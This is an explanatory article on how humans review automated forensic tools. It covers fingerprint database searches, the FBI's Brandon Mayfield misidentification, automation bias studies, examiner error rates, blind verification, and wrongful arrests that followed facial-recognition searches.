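# Human oversight of automated analysis in forensic and safety investigations

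## How automated tools enter an investigation

Human oversight of automated analysis means that a qualified person tests a computer program's output before an investigation relies on it. Forensic laboratories use such programs to search fingerprint databases and weigh DNA evidence. Police departments use them to search for faces and detect gunfire, and accident investigators use them to sort written reports by cause. Most results from these programs can be either candidate outputs or autonomous decisions. A candidate output is a label, match or score that a person must test before it counts as a finding. An autonomous decision takes effect without that test, either because the designers left the person out or because the person's review has become a formality.

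Investigators can use the same software output as a lead to check or as support for a warrant. Suppose a face-search program returns a man's photograph with a similarity score of 92. One detective treats the result as an investigative lead, meaning information that justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest or a finding, and starts checking where the man was at the time of the crime. Another detective attaches the photograph to a warrant application without checking the match.

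### Search, label, measure, conclude

Tools do four different jobs in an investigation, and each job leaves the reviewer with something different to check.

A search tool compares one item with a stored collection and returns a ranked list of possible matches, called a candidate list. The Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), a long-established example, ranks stored prints by their similarity to a print from a crime scene. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes these products as traditionally search systems only, with limited support for the rest of an examiner's work. A search can miss the right person or return a very similar print from someone else, as happened in 2004 when the FBI wrongly tied the Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield to a print from the Madrid train bombings.

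A labelling tool sorts an item into a category, for example by classifying a bang as a gunshot or an accident report as describing a loss of control. To check a label, the reviewer needs the original recording or text. A measuring tool attaches a number, such as the similarity of two prints or the strength of a DNA result (a likelihood ratio, which a later section explains). To check a number, the reviewer needs the inputs and needs to know how often numbers of that size have supported the wrong conclusion. A concluding tool gives an answer to the question under investigation, such as that a particular man left the print or that a particular bearing caused the derailment.

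Some systems perform several tasks in sequence, so an error in one can carry into the next. *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* (2025), a thought experiment without casework data, describes an imaginary program that predicts a person's sex, height range and broad ethnic group from a partial fingerprint found at a burglary. The program then uses that profile to search 10,000 mugshots and returns ten faces. The paper cites real research in which programs predicted sex from partial prints with 70 to 95% accuracy, depending on the dataset. If the search used predicted sex as a strict filter, a wrong prediction would remove the right person before anyone compared a face, and an investigator could not detect the mistake from the ten remaining photographs.

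### Six levels of algorithm influence

Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, proposed a six-level scale for how far a program's output should determine the expert's conclusion, modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. They meant it for disciplines such as fingerprint comparison, where examiners have traditionally relied on trained judgment with few measurements. The examples for Levels 1 to 4 below are invented.

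| Level | How the conclusion comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No algorithm | The examiner judges by eye and experience. | AFIS retrieves prints to compare, and an examiner alone decides whether any of them matches. |
| 1: Algorithm assistance | The examiner forms an opinion, then may run the algorithm and may disregard it. | Having decided that two prints match, an examiner runs a scoring program, gets a low score and keeps her opinion. |
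| 2: Algorithm quality control | The examiner forms an opinion, then must run the algorithm. Written procedures settle any conflict. | A laboratory will not report a match unless the score passes a fixed threshold. |
| 3: Algorithm informed evaluation | The algorithm runs first, and the examiner forms an opinion with the output in view. | An examiner reads the score, then studies the prints. The laboratory reports a match only if both support it. |
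| 4: Algorithm dominated evaluation | The output is the conclusion. The examiner checks that the program suits the evidence and ran correctly. | An examiner confirms that a print is clear enough for the program and reports the program's figure. |
| 5: Algorithm only | The system reports its output with no person involved. | A system compares ten clear prints taken from a known person with a set already on file. |

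Up to Level 2, the examiner commits to an opinion before seeing any output, so the output can support or contradict the opinion but cannot have shaped it. From Level 3 upward, the examiner sees the output first. Swofford and Champod expect this difference to matter in court as well. If a judge excluded the algorithm at Level 2, the expert's opinion would probably stand, whereas at Level 5 almost nothing would be left.

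For prints from crime scenes, they recommend a short trial at Level 1, with Level 2 or 3 as the eventual goal. They consider Level 4 possible with the technology of 2021 but likely to unsettle practitioners, because the available algorithms did not use every feature that examiners use. They consider Level 5 practical only for good-quality prints from known people. They describe the output of DNA mixture software as the "sole basis" of the information, because people find such mixtures hard to interpret unaided. This places the software near Level 4, whatever the laboratory might prefer.

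The scale describes written procedure, and practice can differ from it. At Level 3 the output is formally a candidate, but if an examiner never disagrees with the score, the laboratory is in effect operating at Level 5, even though the examiner still signs the result. The scale also has a problem at Level 0. Swofford and Champod place an AFIS search there because the examiner makes the comparison, but the search determines which prints the examiner sees and in what order.

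### Automation bias

The order in which an automated tool lists its results can affect how examiners judge them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it did not flag, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers ran searches in an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) and shuffled the results before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and called it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

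Stewart and Kukucka's experiment gave a more mixed result. They analysed responses from 149 adults recruited online, after excluding seven who had guessed the study's purpose. Participants saw a robber's face from a surveillance camera and three photographs that a face-search program had supposedly picked out, with scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned to the photographs at random. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, the face with the top score averaged 4.21, the middle one 3.58 and the lowest 3.20. The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they accused. Among those who named someone, the split was 34.5, 31.8 and 33.6%.

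The researchers in that experiment chose three lookalikes, all presumably innocent, and let participants answer "none of them". Even so, 110 of the 149 named someone. The participants were untrained, and most did badly on an attention check, so the figure does not indicate the error rate of professional examiners. It does suggest that being shown a list of candidates can strongly encourage people to choose one.

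### A worked database search

Some invented numbers show what a reviewer is up against. Police search a print from a burglary against a database that holds one million records of people other than the offender. The system's false match rate, the share of comparisons between different sources that it wrongly calls a match, is 1 in 100,000. On average the search therefore produces

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false candidates.

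The probability that the offender's own print is on file is 0.6, and if it is, the system finds it with probability 0.95. The expected number of true candidates is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Over many such searches, the share of candidates who are the right person is

0.57 / (0.57 + 10) ≈ 5%.

A system that errs once in 100,000 comparisons has produced a list on which about 95% of the names are wrong. In 43% of searches, the right person is not on the list.

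Suppose a reviewer going through the candidates keeps 95% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. A colleague who is swayed by the tool also keeps 95% of the true ones but rejects only 60% of the false ones.

| | True candidates left | False candidates left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.57 | 10 | about 5% |
| Reviewer who rejects 90% of false candidates | 0.54 | 1 | about 35% |
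| Reviewer who rejects 60% of false candidates | 0.54 | 4 | about 12% |

Before review, the odds that a candidate is right are 0.57 to 10. Review multiplies those odds by the share of true candidates kept, divided by the share of false candidates kept. The careful reviewer keeps 95% of true candidates and 10% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 9.5. The swayed reviewer keeps 95% and 40%, which multiplies them by about 2.4. A reviewer who approves everything, or who throws out half of the list at random, leaves the odds unchanged. Review helps only to the extent that the reviewer adds independent evidence, and someone who accepts a candidate because the program scored it highly is counting the program's evidence twice.

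About two in three of the candidates that even the careful reviewer keeps are wrong. For 95% of the candidates she keeps to be right, she would have to reject roughly 99.7% of the false ones. Separate evidence, such as phone records or an alibi, can help rule out false candidates, which is a good reason to treat a search result as a lead.

The 90% figure is also too high if it comes from tests on random pairs of prints, because the ten false candidates are the prints that looked most like the burglar's out of a million. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* notes that a larger database makes an AFIS more likely to find "look-alikes", prints from other people that closely resemble the one from the scene. With ten million non-matching records, the hypothetical search would return 100 false candidates. The share of correct candidates before review would drop to around 0.5%, or a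 little under 1% even if the offender were certain to be on file.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can contribute independently only if they can examine how the output was produced. The analytic chain is every step from the raw evidence to the reported conclusion, including software versions, settings, inputs, outputs and human edits. In a fingerprint search, someone photographs the print and adjusts the contrast. Software marks the minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, then compares them with the database and ranks the results. An examiner then compares the prints side by side. If the examiner moves two of the minutiae after seeing the top candidate, that edit is also part of the chain and may be the most important part.

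The audit trail is the record that lets someone else reconstruct and test the chain. Osborne writes in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* that outsiders must be able to understand what was done to reach an expert opinion, by whom and why, and with what assumptions and limitations. For a database search, this should mean keeping the whole candidate list with its scores. If the file holds only the chosen print, a defence expert cannot tell whether it ranked first or fortieth, or whether the examiner looked at the others.

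Validation measures a method's error rates by testing it on cases with known answers, under conditions like those of real use. Even a complete record of one case cannot provide those rates. Swofford and Champod want the laboratory to define the intended use before testing begins. The test samples should vary in type, quality and condition as casework does, and for a machine-learning system they must be separate from the training samples. They also want outsiders to have the source code and the working software, or at least the software. Each laboratory should then confirm the results with its own staff and procedures, and check again when software or hardware changes.

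In the burglary example, a false match rate measured on clean prints is of little use if the burglar left a smear. Validating the program also gives only one of the example's two error rates. A laboratory that has never measured how many false candidates its reviewers reject under their normal working conditions cannot tell whether 35% or 12% of its final list is correct.

### Rule 702

In US federal courts, the main legal check on such evidence is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. Lawyers often call its test the Daubert standard, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. According to the committee notes printed in the U.S. Code (2023), *Daubert* made trial judges gatekeepers who must exclude unreliable expert testimony, and the 1999 *Kumho Tire* decision extended this duty to all experts, scientific or not.

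Since December 2023, a party offering an expert has had to show the court that, more likely than not, the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Judicature, 2024), written by the reporter to the committee that drafted the change, explains that many courts had been admitting experts who had too little data or misapplied their methods, and leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give the testimony. In its note on the amendment, the committee also tells forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and asks judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

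Rule 702 is a real test of a tool's output, but it applies late, when an expert is about to testify. A detective can act on a candidate list, and a suspect can plead guilty, even if no judge has considered whether the search was reliable.

### Blame and prevention

A criminal investigation tries to establish who is responsible for an act, while a safety investigation looks for the causes of an accident so that it does not happen again. The regulations of the National Transportation Safety Board (2022), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describe its inquiries as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. The Board determines one or more probable causes and issues safety recommendations, but does not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. US law also restricts the use of its reports in lawsuits. *Annex 13* (2024), a standard of the UN's civil aviation agency,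 ICAO, likewise makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the final report sets out findings, causes or contributing factors, and recommendations.

Errors have different consequences in criminal and safety investigations. A false match in a criminal case can put an innocent person in jail, while a false cause in an accident report can send money and attention to the wrong repair and leave the real hazard in service. Early in a safety investigation, a long list of doubtful causes does little harm because investigators can work through it and drop most of them, and missing a cause is the greater worry. A long list of doubtful suspects does more harm because the police may question or arrest anyone on it.

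Safety investigations also have no adverse parties, so nobody has the job of attacking a weak computer result, as the defence has every reason to do in a criminal trial. Companies involved in the accident may supply technical staff, but they have their own interests, so more depends on the investigators' review.

The same crash can lead to both a forensic and a safety investigation. In March 2026 ICAO announced an amendment to Annex 13 after concern about accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference. Some safety investigations had ended early or passed entirely to other organisations, at times with no final report. The changes, which apply from November 2028, include guidance on conflicts of interest and clarify that safety investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence.

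### Machine authority and expert authority

The main arguments for giving tools more authority are consistency, scale and measurable error. Swofford and Champod note that fingerprint examiners can disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments, especially on marginal prints. A fixed program applies the same procedure every time. It can also make a million comparisons, which no examiner can. A laboratory can measure its error rate by running it on thousands of known pairs and counting the mistakes. Swofford and Champod cite a review of 136 studies, in fields from medical diagnosis to parole, which found that statistical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than expert judgment. They don't list fingerprint comparison among those fields, so the finding applies to it only by analogy.

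In five experiments, Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, had people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated recognition system. The help improved their accuracy, but they never matched the accuracy of the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed the experiments in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and described the aided performance as suboptimal. In a further study, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants who trusted automation more gained more from its help.

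Deference to the tool was the whole problem in the burglary example but not here, mostly because the setting is different. In a one-to-one comparison, a person who disagrees with a highly accurate system is usually wrong. In a search of a million records, the same low error rate produces a list of mostly wrong people, and a reviewer who trusts the list will accept them. Advice to trust or distrust the tool is useful only when it is clear which of these tasks the reviewer has.

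The main case for expert authority is that experts can consider context, answer for their decisions and handle unusual cases. An examiner may notice that a finger twisted on the glass or that two prints overlap, when the program cannot represent either. But context can also bias examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Knowing how the trace was made helps examiners, and they can compare prints without knowing anything about the suspect.

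Validation covers only the kinds of case that someone has tested, and an expert may recognise that the present case is of a different kind. An expert can also explain an opinion under cross-examination and answer for it afterwards. But experts can do these things only while they keep their skill. Osborne worries that a tool may work well enough, for long enough, that people stop looking closely and lose the experience that made them experts. She would ask whether a reviewer can explain what the tool did, recognise when it might be wrong, and describe how it influenced their own thinking. A reviewer who cannot do these things could still sign the report, but could tell a court little when questioned.

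## Fingerprint database searches and the Mayfield error

### From mark to candidate list

A fingerprint search system, or AFIS, holds the prints of known people, which officials record under controlled conditions, usually by rolling all ten fingertips across a card or scanner. An investigator can search the system with a crime-scene mark, which American examiners call a latent print. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General explains in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) that such marks often reproduce only a small fraction of the ridge detail in a full print. Pressure, sideways movement and the surface can also distort them.

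In the FBI system of that period, an examiner encoded the mark by picking out its minutiae on a digital image. The computer compared those points with the prints on file, scored each print on how well it corresponded, and returned the 10 or 20 highest-scoring prints. The examiner then compared each candidate with the mark side by side on a screen and could report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Examiners call their method ACE-V, for analysis of the mark, comparison, evaluation, and verification by a second examiner.

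In "lights-out" operation, the computer reports an identification and no examiner looks at the prints. This is the top level of the scale that Swofford and Champod proposed. Agencies accept it when they compare one full set of prints with another, as when police book someone and check whether he is already on file under a different name. Both sets clearly show several fingers in known positions, and an officer can take the prints again if the result is doubtful.

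A crime-scene mark usually comes from all or part of one finger, and nobody knows which finger. An examiner has to decide whether a broken line is a ridge that ends or a ridge that failed to print, and cannot get a better copy. The person who left the mark may not be in the database.

### The Madrid print

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, and sent images of the fingerprints they had recovered to the FBI through Interpol. The Inspector General later investigated how the FBI handled one of these prints and published the results in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

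According to the report's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, encoded the mark and ran the computer search on 15 March. He searched three files in a system that held the prints of more than 47 million people. He found no match among the candidates from two of the files. From the criminal file's list of 20 candidates, he settled on the print that the computer had ranked fourth. He then stopped comparing the others, following laboratory practice.

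The list gave no names. Green learned only afterwards that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager in 1985. The authorities had dismissed the charge.

Michael Wieners, a unit chief, viewed the two prints on Green's screen and told him the comparison looked good. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before formally verifying the identification on 19 March. The upper left of the mark did not fit Mayfield's finger, which gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that that part came from a separate touch.

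Two more examiners took an informal look. Both noticed dissimilarities and said they lacked the time to finish. One of them thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Another unit chief reviewed the written report, but only for format and required contents.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance the day Massey verified the print. On 13 April the Spanish police reported the result as "Negativo". Two days later the laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident", and on 21 April Wieners went to Madrid to explain the FBI's position. On 6 May agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone the authorities may detain to obtain his testimony. A court-appointed examiner, Kenneth Moses, agreed with the FBI.

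On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the mark belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield was released the next day after two weeks in detention, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised. He sued and received close to $2 million, according to a case study circulated by Dearborn Schools (2015), a Michigan school district. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* reports that the laboratory also began reviewing the cases of prisoners awaiting execution who might have been convicted or sentenced on an FBI fingerprint identification.

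### What went wrong in the comparison

Mayfield's fingerprint did resemble Daoud's. Green charted 15 points of agreement between the mark and Mayfield's print, and the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes* concluded that 10 of them corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger. Moses had never seen or read of two prints from different people sharing even eight such points.

The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous places in the mark, and Green had not encoded any of them before he saw Mayfield's print. He had used Mayfield's clear print to decide what the unclear mark showed, which the Inspector General called circular reasoning.

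Green also altered the type or position of five of the seven points he had encoded for the search, each time bringing the mark closer to Mayfield's print. For four of the five, Daoud's prints showed that his first reading had been correct. He told investigators that he routinely ignored his original encoding during the comparison.

The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and ridge edges, none of which matched anything in Daoud's prints. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in a rolled print of Mayfield's finger from his army service, but not in a flat print taken the same day or in the prints from 1985. Elsewhere the examiners explained the differences away. FBI practice allowed no identification if even one difference remained unexplained, but such a rule offers little protection when examiners accept weak explanations.

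When the Spanish police disagreed, the laboratory repeated its conclusion without first asking for their reasons, and it did not give the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. The Inspector General blamed overconfidence in the skill of the FBI's own examiners. He rejected several excuses, including the FBI's early claim that it had worked from a poor image. The image had a resolution of more than 1,000 pixels per inch, and examiners inside and outside the FBI agreed that its quality had not caused the error.

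### Did the ranking matter?

The evidence that automation bias caused the Mayfield error is mixed. A panel of outside fingerprint experts convened by the FBI in June 2004 thought that the power of the computer match had led Green to expect agreement. The Inspector General did not accept excessive faith in the search technology as an explanation. Green's choice also counts against that explanation, because he had passed over three candidates with higher scores.

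The experiment with shuffled candidate lists, mentioned in the previous section, provides better evidence. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror and colleagues (2012) gave 23 working examiners 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, a total of 55,200 comparisons, as part of their normal casework. They varied the position of the true match and found that this affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Examiners also falsely identified some candidates near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

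The sample of examiners was small, but each examiner worked through about 160 lists and believed this was ordinary work. People who know they are being tested may be more careful. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that rank influences professionals, although it can't show whether rank influenced Green.

### Why a larger database finds better lookalikes

The computer's main role in the Mayfield case was to pick out his prints as a possible match. The Inspector General concluded that the search system had worked exactly as intended, because it is designed to retrieve the prints most like the mark. If the person who left the mark is not on file, those are the prints most likely to confuse an examiner.

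Suppose that one finger in 100 million resembles a particular mark closely enough to mislead an expert. If detectives find a suspect through a witness, the chance that one of his ten fingers resembles the mark that closely is about 1 in 10 million. The FBI's databases held more than 470 million fingerprints, so a search of all of them would turn up four or five such prints on average. The rate is invented, but the comparison holds for any rate.

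One member of the outside panel, Ken Smith, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, and said all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. That proportion is high, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many correct identifications came from searches.

Examiners call such a lookalike a close non-match. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) collects the results of earlier tests. In one study, 11 of 124 examiners wrongly matched a misleading pair of prints, and in another, 3 of 29 made the same error on the same pair. A third study included that pair and a new one in mandatory proficiency tests at 125 Chinese agencies. False identifications made up 15.9% of the answers for the original pair and 28.1%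 for the new one.

To give examiners practice with such cases, Eldridge and colleagues built a library of about 5,500 marks from 100 volunteers, together with the closest wrong candidates that partner agencies could find. Ten experts chose areas of skin that they expected to produce lookalikes. Their warning signs included arch patterns and small ambiguous features. The Madrid mark was an arch with a small ambiguous feature, the top of a small loop in one ridge, which Green read as a dot.

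### The newest accuracy study

Most comparisons are easier than these. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 practising examiners on pairs obtained by searching the FBI's newer and larger system, Next Generation Identification. They assigned each examiner 80 pairs from different sources and 20 from the same source. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report that the marks came from 150 fingers of 23 people and that the examiners did not know the proportion of same-source pairs.

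| Examiner's response | Pairs from the same source | Pairs from different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false identifications) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (misses) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Mark of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One participant made most of the false identifications, and the rate among the others was less than half the overall rate. No two examiners made the same false identification, although more than one examiner made the same wrong exclusion in 15% of cases where a wrong exclusion occurred. The researchers had worried that a larger database would produce more false identifications, but found no evidence of an increase over an earlier study. They suggest that the precautions some agencies take with database searches may be working.

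That earlier study, from 2011, found a false positive rate of 0.1%, or one error in every 1,000 comparisons of prints from different people. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, misreads this as one error in every 1,000 identifications. In the 2025 study, about 20 of the examiners' roughly 1,800 identifications were wrong, a little over 1%. That share would be higher if a smaller proportion of the pairs came from the same person.

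The study is good evidence that examiners rarely mistake a typical search candidate for the source of a print. It can't measure the effect of a ranked list, because participants judged separate pairs in a fixed order. The error rate on the hardest of the 151 different-source pairs could also be much higher than the average.

### Why several reviewers were not several checks

Four experienced examiners endorsed the identification, three before Mayfield's arrest and Moses after it. Massey knew Green's conclusion before he started, and Wieners knew both men's conclusions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent reviews would have been. Wieners admitted that his respect for the two men had biased his review. He also told investigators that since becoming unit chief in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit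 had completed thousands of identifications.

Several members of the outside panel called the later reviews "tainted". The Inspector General was more cautious, and found too little evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes on his reasoning, and colleagues said he would not have deferred to Green. The Inspector General also gave weight to Moses's agreement, because he did not work for the FBI and was free of pressure from colleagues there. But Moses later described how his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he evidently knew the FBI's conclusion when he examined the print.

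Examiners who don't know one another's answers can still make the same mistake, because they all compare the same mark and print. If each of three examiners has a 0.2% chance of a false identification and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about 8 times in a billion. On a pair that 28.1% of examiners falsely identify as a match, all three will be wrong about 2% of the time. The search had selected Mayfield's print because it resembled the mark, so the second calculation is probably closer to his case.

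Knowledge of Mayfield's background added to the problem later. The Inspector General found that nobody in the laboratory knew his religion when Green identified him. By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. Wieners conceded that the examiners might have been more sceptical if the search had returned someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising.

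### A workflow that protects the second look

The main remedies control what each examiner knows and when. In the general design, which researchers call sequential unmasking, the examiner records a judgment at each stage before seeing the information for the next.

The examiner marks and describes the features of the crime-scene mark, including how clear each one is, and saves that record before opening the candidate list. The FBI adopted a version of this rule after the Mayfield error, and by 2011 examiners had to document their analysis before viewing any known print. An examiner may still revise a feature during the comparison, but must give a reason and keep the original on file. Under such a rule, anyone who checked Green's work could have seen his five alterations.

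The record takes time to make, and a strict ban on revising it would make laboratories miss some true matches. Examiners sometimes can't tell whether a ridge ends or splits until they see a known print beside it.

The software can also shuffle the candidates and hide their scores. This removes the cue that Dror and colleagues found to affect examiners, but it also removes useful information about which candidates the software rated most similar. If the true match is first on a list of 20 and the examiner stops after identifying it, the ranked list requires one comparison, while a shuffled list requires an average of 10.5. A laboratory could have the examiner judge every candidate before the software reveals the ranks, which would prevent an early stop like Green's but would always take 20 comparisons. Shuffling would probably have done little for Mayfield, because he was not at the top of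 the list.

The last step is blind verification, in which a second examiner analyses the mark and compares the prints without knowing the first result. The laboratory also has to send the verifier some pairs that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, because a verifier who receives only identifications can guess what the first examiner decided. Adding one such pair for every identification doubles the number of verifications. In a laboratory with two examiners, who may discuss their cases every day, it may be impossible to keep the first result secret.

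The outside panel recommended blind verification, and a second verification in designated cases. It would be sensible to designate cases in which a mark led to a suspect only through a database search and there is no other evidence against him.

If the two examiners disagree, the laboratory should do more than ask a supervisor which of them made the mistake, a procedure the Inspector General thought could discourage FBI verifiers from dissenting. He would have preferred the FBI to respond to the Spanish objection by learning the full basis for it and then bringing in a fresh examiner. He also wanted the FBI to use "inconclusive" more often, which would have let Green report that he could neither identify nor exclude Mayfield. At the time, an examiner in that position would usually have declared the mark to be of no value, and investigators would not have heard of a possible suspect. The drawback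 of more inconclusive results is that some guilty people would escape identification.

### When to rely on an expert or a machine

A judge or detective who receives a fingerprint result can't repeat the analysis, but has to decide whether to use the result. Biedermann and Lau, in *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence* (2024), treat this as a decision under uncertainty. They argue that a good overall accuracy rate isn't enough, because the decision depends on the probability that this particular result is correct and on how bad it would be to rely on a wrong result or ignore a correct one.

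They use "rely" to mean only that a person takes the output into account. An investigator can rely on an identification without yet deciding that the suspect is guilty. The example below applies this idea to two uses of an identification, with invented losses.

| Use of the identification | Choice | Loss if it is correct | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to check where someone was | Rely | 0 | 1 |
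| | Do not rely | 10 | 0 |
| Support for an arrest warrant | Rely | 0 | 100 |
| | Do not rely | 1 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the identification is correct. Relying on it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a wrong identification. Ignoring it has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from neglecting a correct one. Relying is the better choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > loss from relying on a wrong identification / loss from ignoring a correct one.

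With these figures, a detective should check the person's whereabouts if *p* is above about 9%, while a judge should count the identification towards a warrant only if *p* is above 99%.

The value of *p* depends on both the examiner and the other evidence. In the 2025 study, an identification was roughly 300 times as likely on a true pair as on a false one. If the other evidence gives even odds that the suspect left the mark, an identification raises *p* to about 99.7%, which is enough for the warrant. If the suspect is one name on a candidate list, and the odds before the examiner looks are 1 to 20, the same identification raises *p* to only about 94%.

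The same test applies to a machine. When police compare two clean sets of ten prints, *p* can be high enough to rely on the computer alone. In the previous section's hypothetical burglary search, about 5% of the raw candidates were correct, below even the 9% needed for a lead. After a careful examiner reviewed them, the figure was 35%, high enough to justify further inquiry but far too low for an arrest.

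A detective has to decide whether to visit the suspect, and an official has to set a threshold, even though someone who reasons with probabilities can in principle give weak evidence a little weight instead of relying on it or ignoring it. The losses also depend on values, so a detective, a judge and an innocent suspect would probably fill in the table differently. A laboratory can't settle that disagreement by publishing its error rate.

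A fingerprint report can state how difficult the mark was. If a pair misleads 28.1% of examiners, and examiners recognise true pairs at the rate in the 2025 study, an identification is only about twice as likely when the prints come from the same finger as when they do not. With starting odds of 1 to 20, an identification would raise the probability that the prints come from the same finger to about 10%. The affidavit for Mayfield's arrest described a "100% identification". Another FBI unit chief, who re-examined the mark after the Spanish police had named Daoud, rated its quality at 2 or 3 out of 10.

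## Police facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Police search for a face much as they search for a fingerprint. They start with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes such a system in Britain that draws on more than 16.5 million facial records. The main difference is who reviews the results. A fingerprint goes to a trained examiner, but anyone can form an opinion on whether two faces match, so detectives, bank staff and eyewitnesses all end up as reviewers.

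### One search, step by step

NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the New York police's written policy, covers each step of a search. If a shop camera records a robbery, for example, the detective sends stills from the video to the department's specially trained facial recognition investigators. One of them picks a probe image and may crop it, rotate it or correct its brightness, but may not alter the face. The software compares the image with arrest and parole photographs and returns a pool of candidates.

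The investigator compares each candidate with the probe image by eye, using features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. If a candidate looks like the robber, the detective checks that person's background, other facial recognition investigators review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. The detective then receives a "possible match report", with a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest or a search warrant. The detective must find the rest of the evidence.

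The second review is weaker than it sounds because the policy does not require it to be blind. The peer reviewers may know whom their colleague chose, and they look at the same two photographs. The policy also does not include the rejected candidates in its list of the report's contents, so a defence lawyer who reads the report may not learn how many other candidates the software returned.

Similarity scores can mislead reviewers too. A score of 99% is the software's measure of how alike two images are, not a 99% chance that they show the same person. A former guard at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, says he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. He said up to half the alerts on his shifts were false, while the casino's security director testified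 that the share was around 10%.

### Where a lead becomes an identification

A lead can turn into an identification when one person describes it to the next. This happened over three messages in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her.

A woman withdrew money from other people's accounts at bank branches in Maryland. A bank investigator sent her picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators, where someone ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The bank investigator told police in one county that the suspect had been identified "using facial recognition software", without explaining who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect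 in the first county.

Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike and obtained warrants. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail. Her lawyers say social media posts tagged to Oklahoma would have supported her alibi.

The warrant application is usually the last chance to catch such an error before an arrest. A judge who reads only that police have "identified" a suspect can't question the facial recognition search behind that claim. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) describes an Indiana case in which the detective did mention the software, but wrote that he had used it to "positively identify the female suspect", although nobody had done any further checking.

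### Why a lineup does not confirm the match

Detectives often try to confirm a facial recognition match by showing a witness a photo lineup. It usually contains the suspect and five "fillers", photographs of people unconnected to the case. If the witness picks the suspect, the detective appears to have two pieces of evidence, one from the software and one from the witness.

The software chose the suspect because he resembles the person in the video, so even if he is innocent, he probably looks more like the offender than the fillers do. A witness who is inclined to pick someone will tend to pick him. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. After Detroit's third known case, its police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup can "taint the photo lineup".

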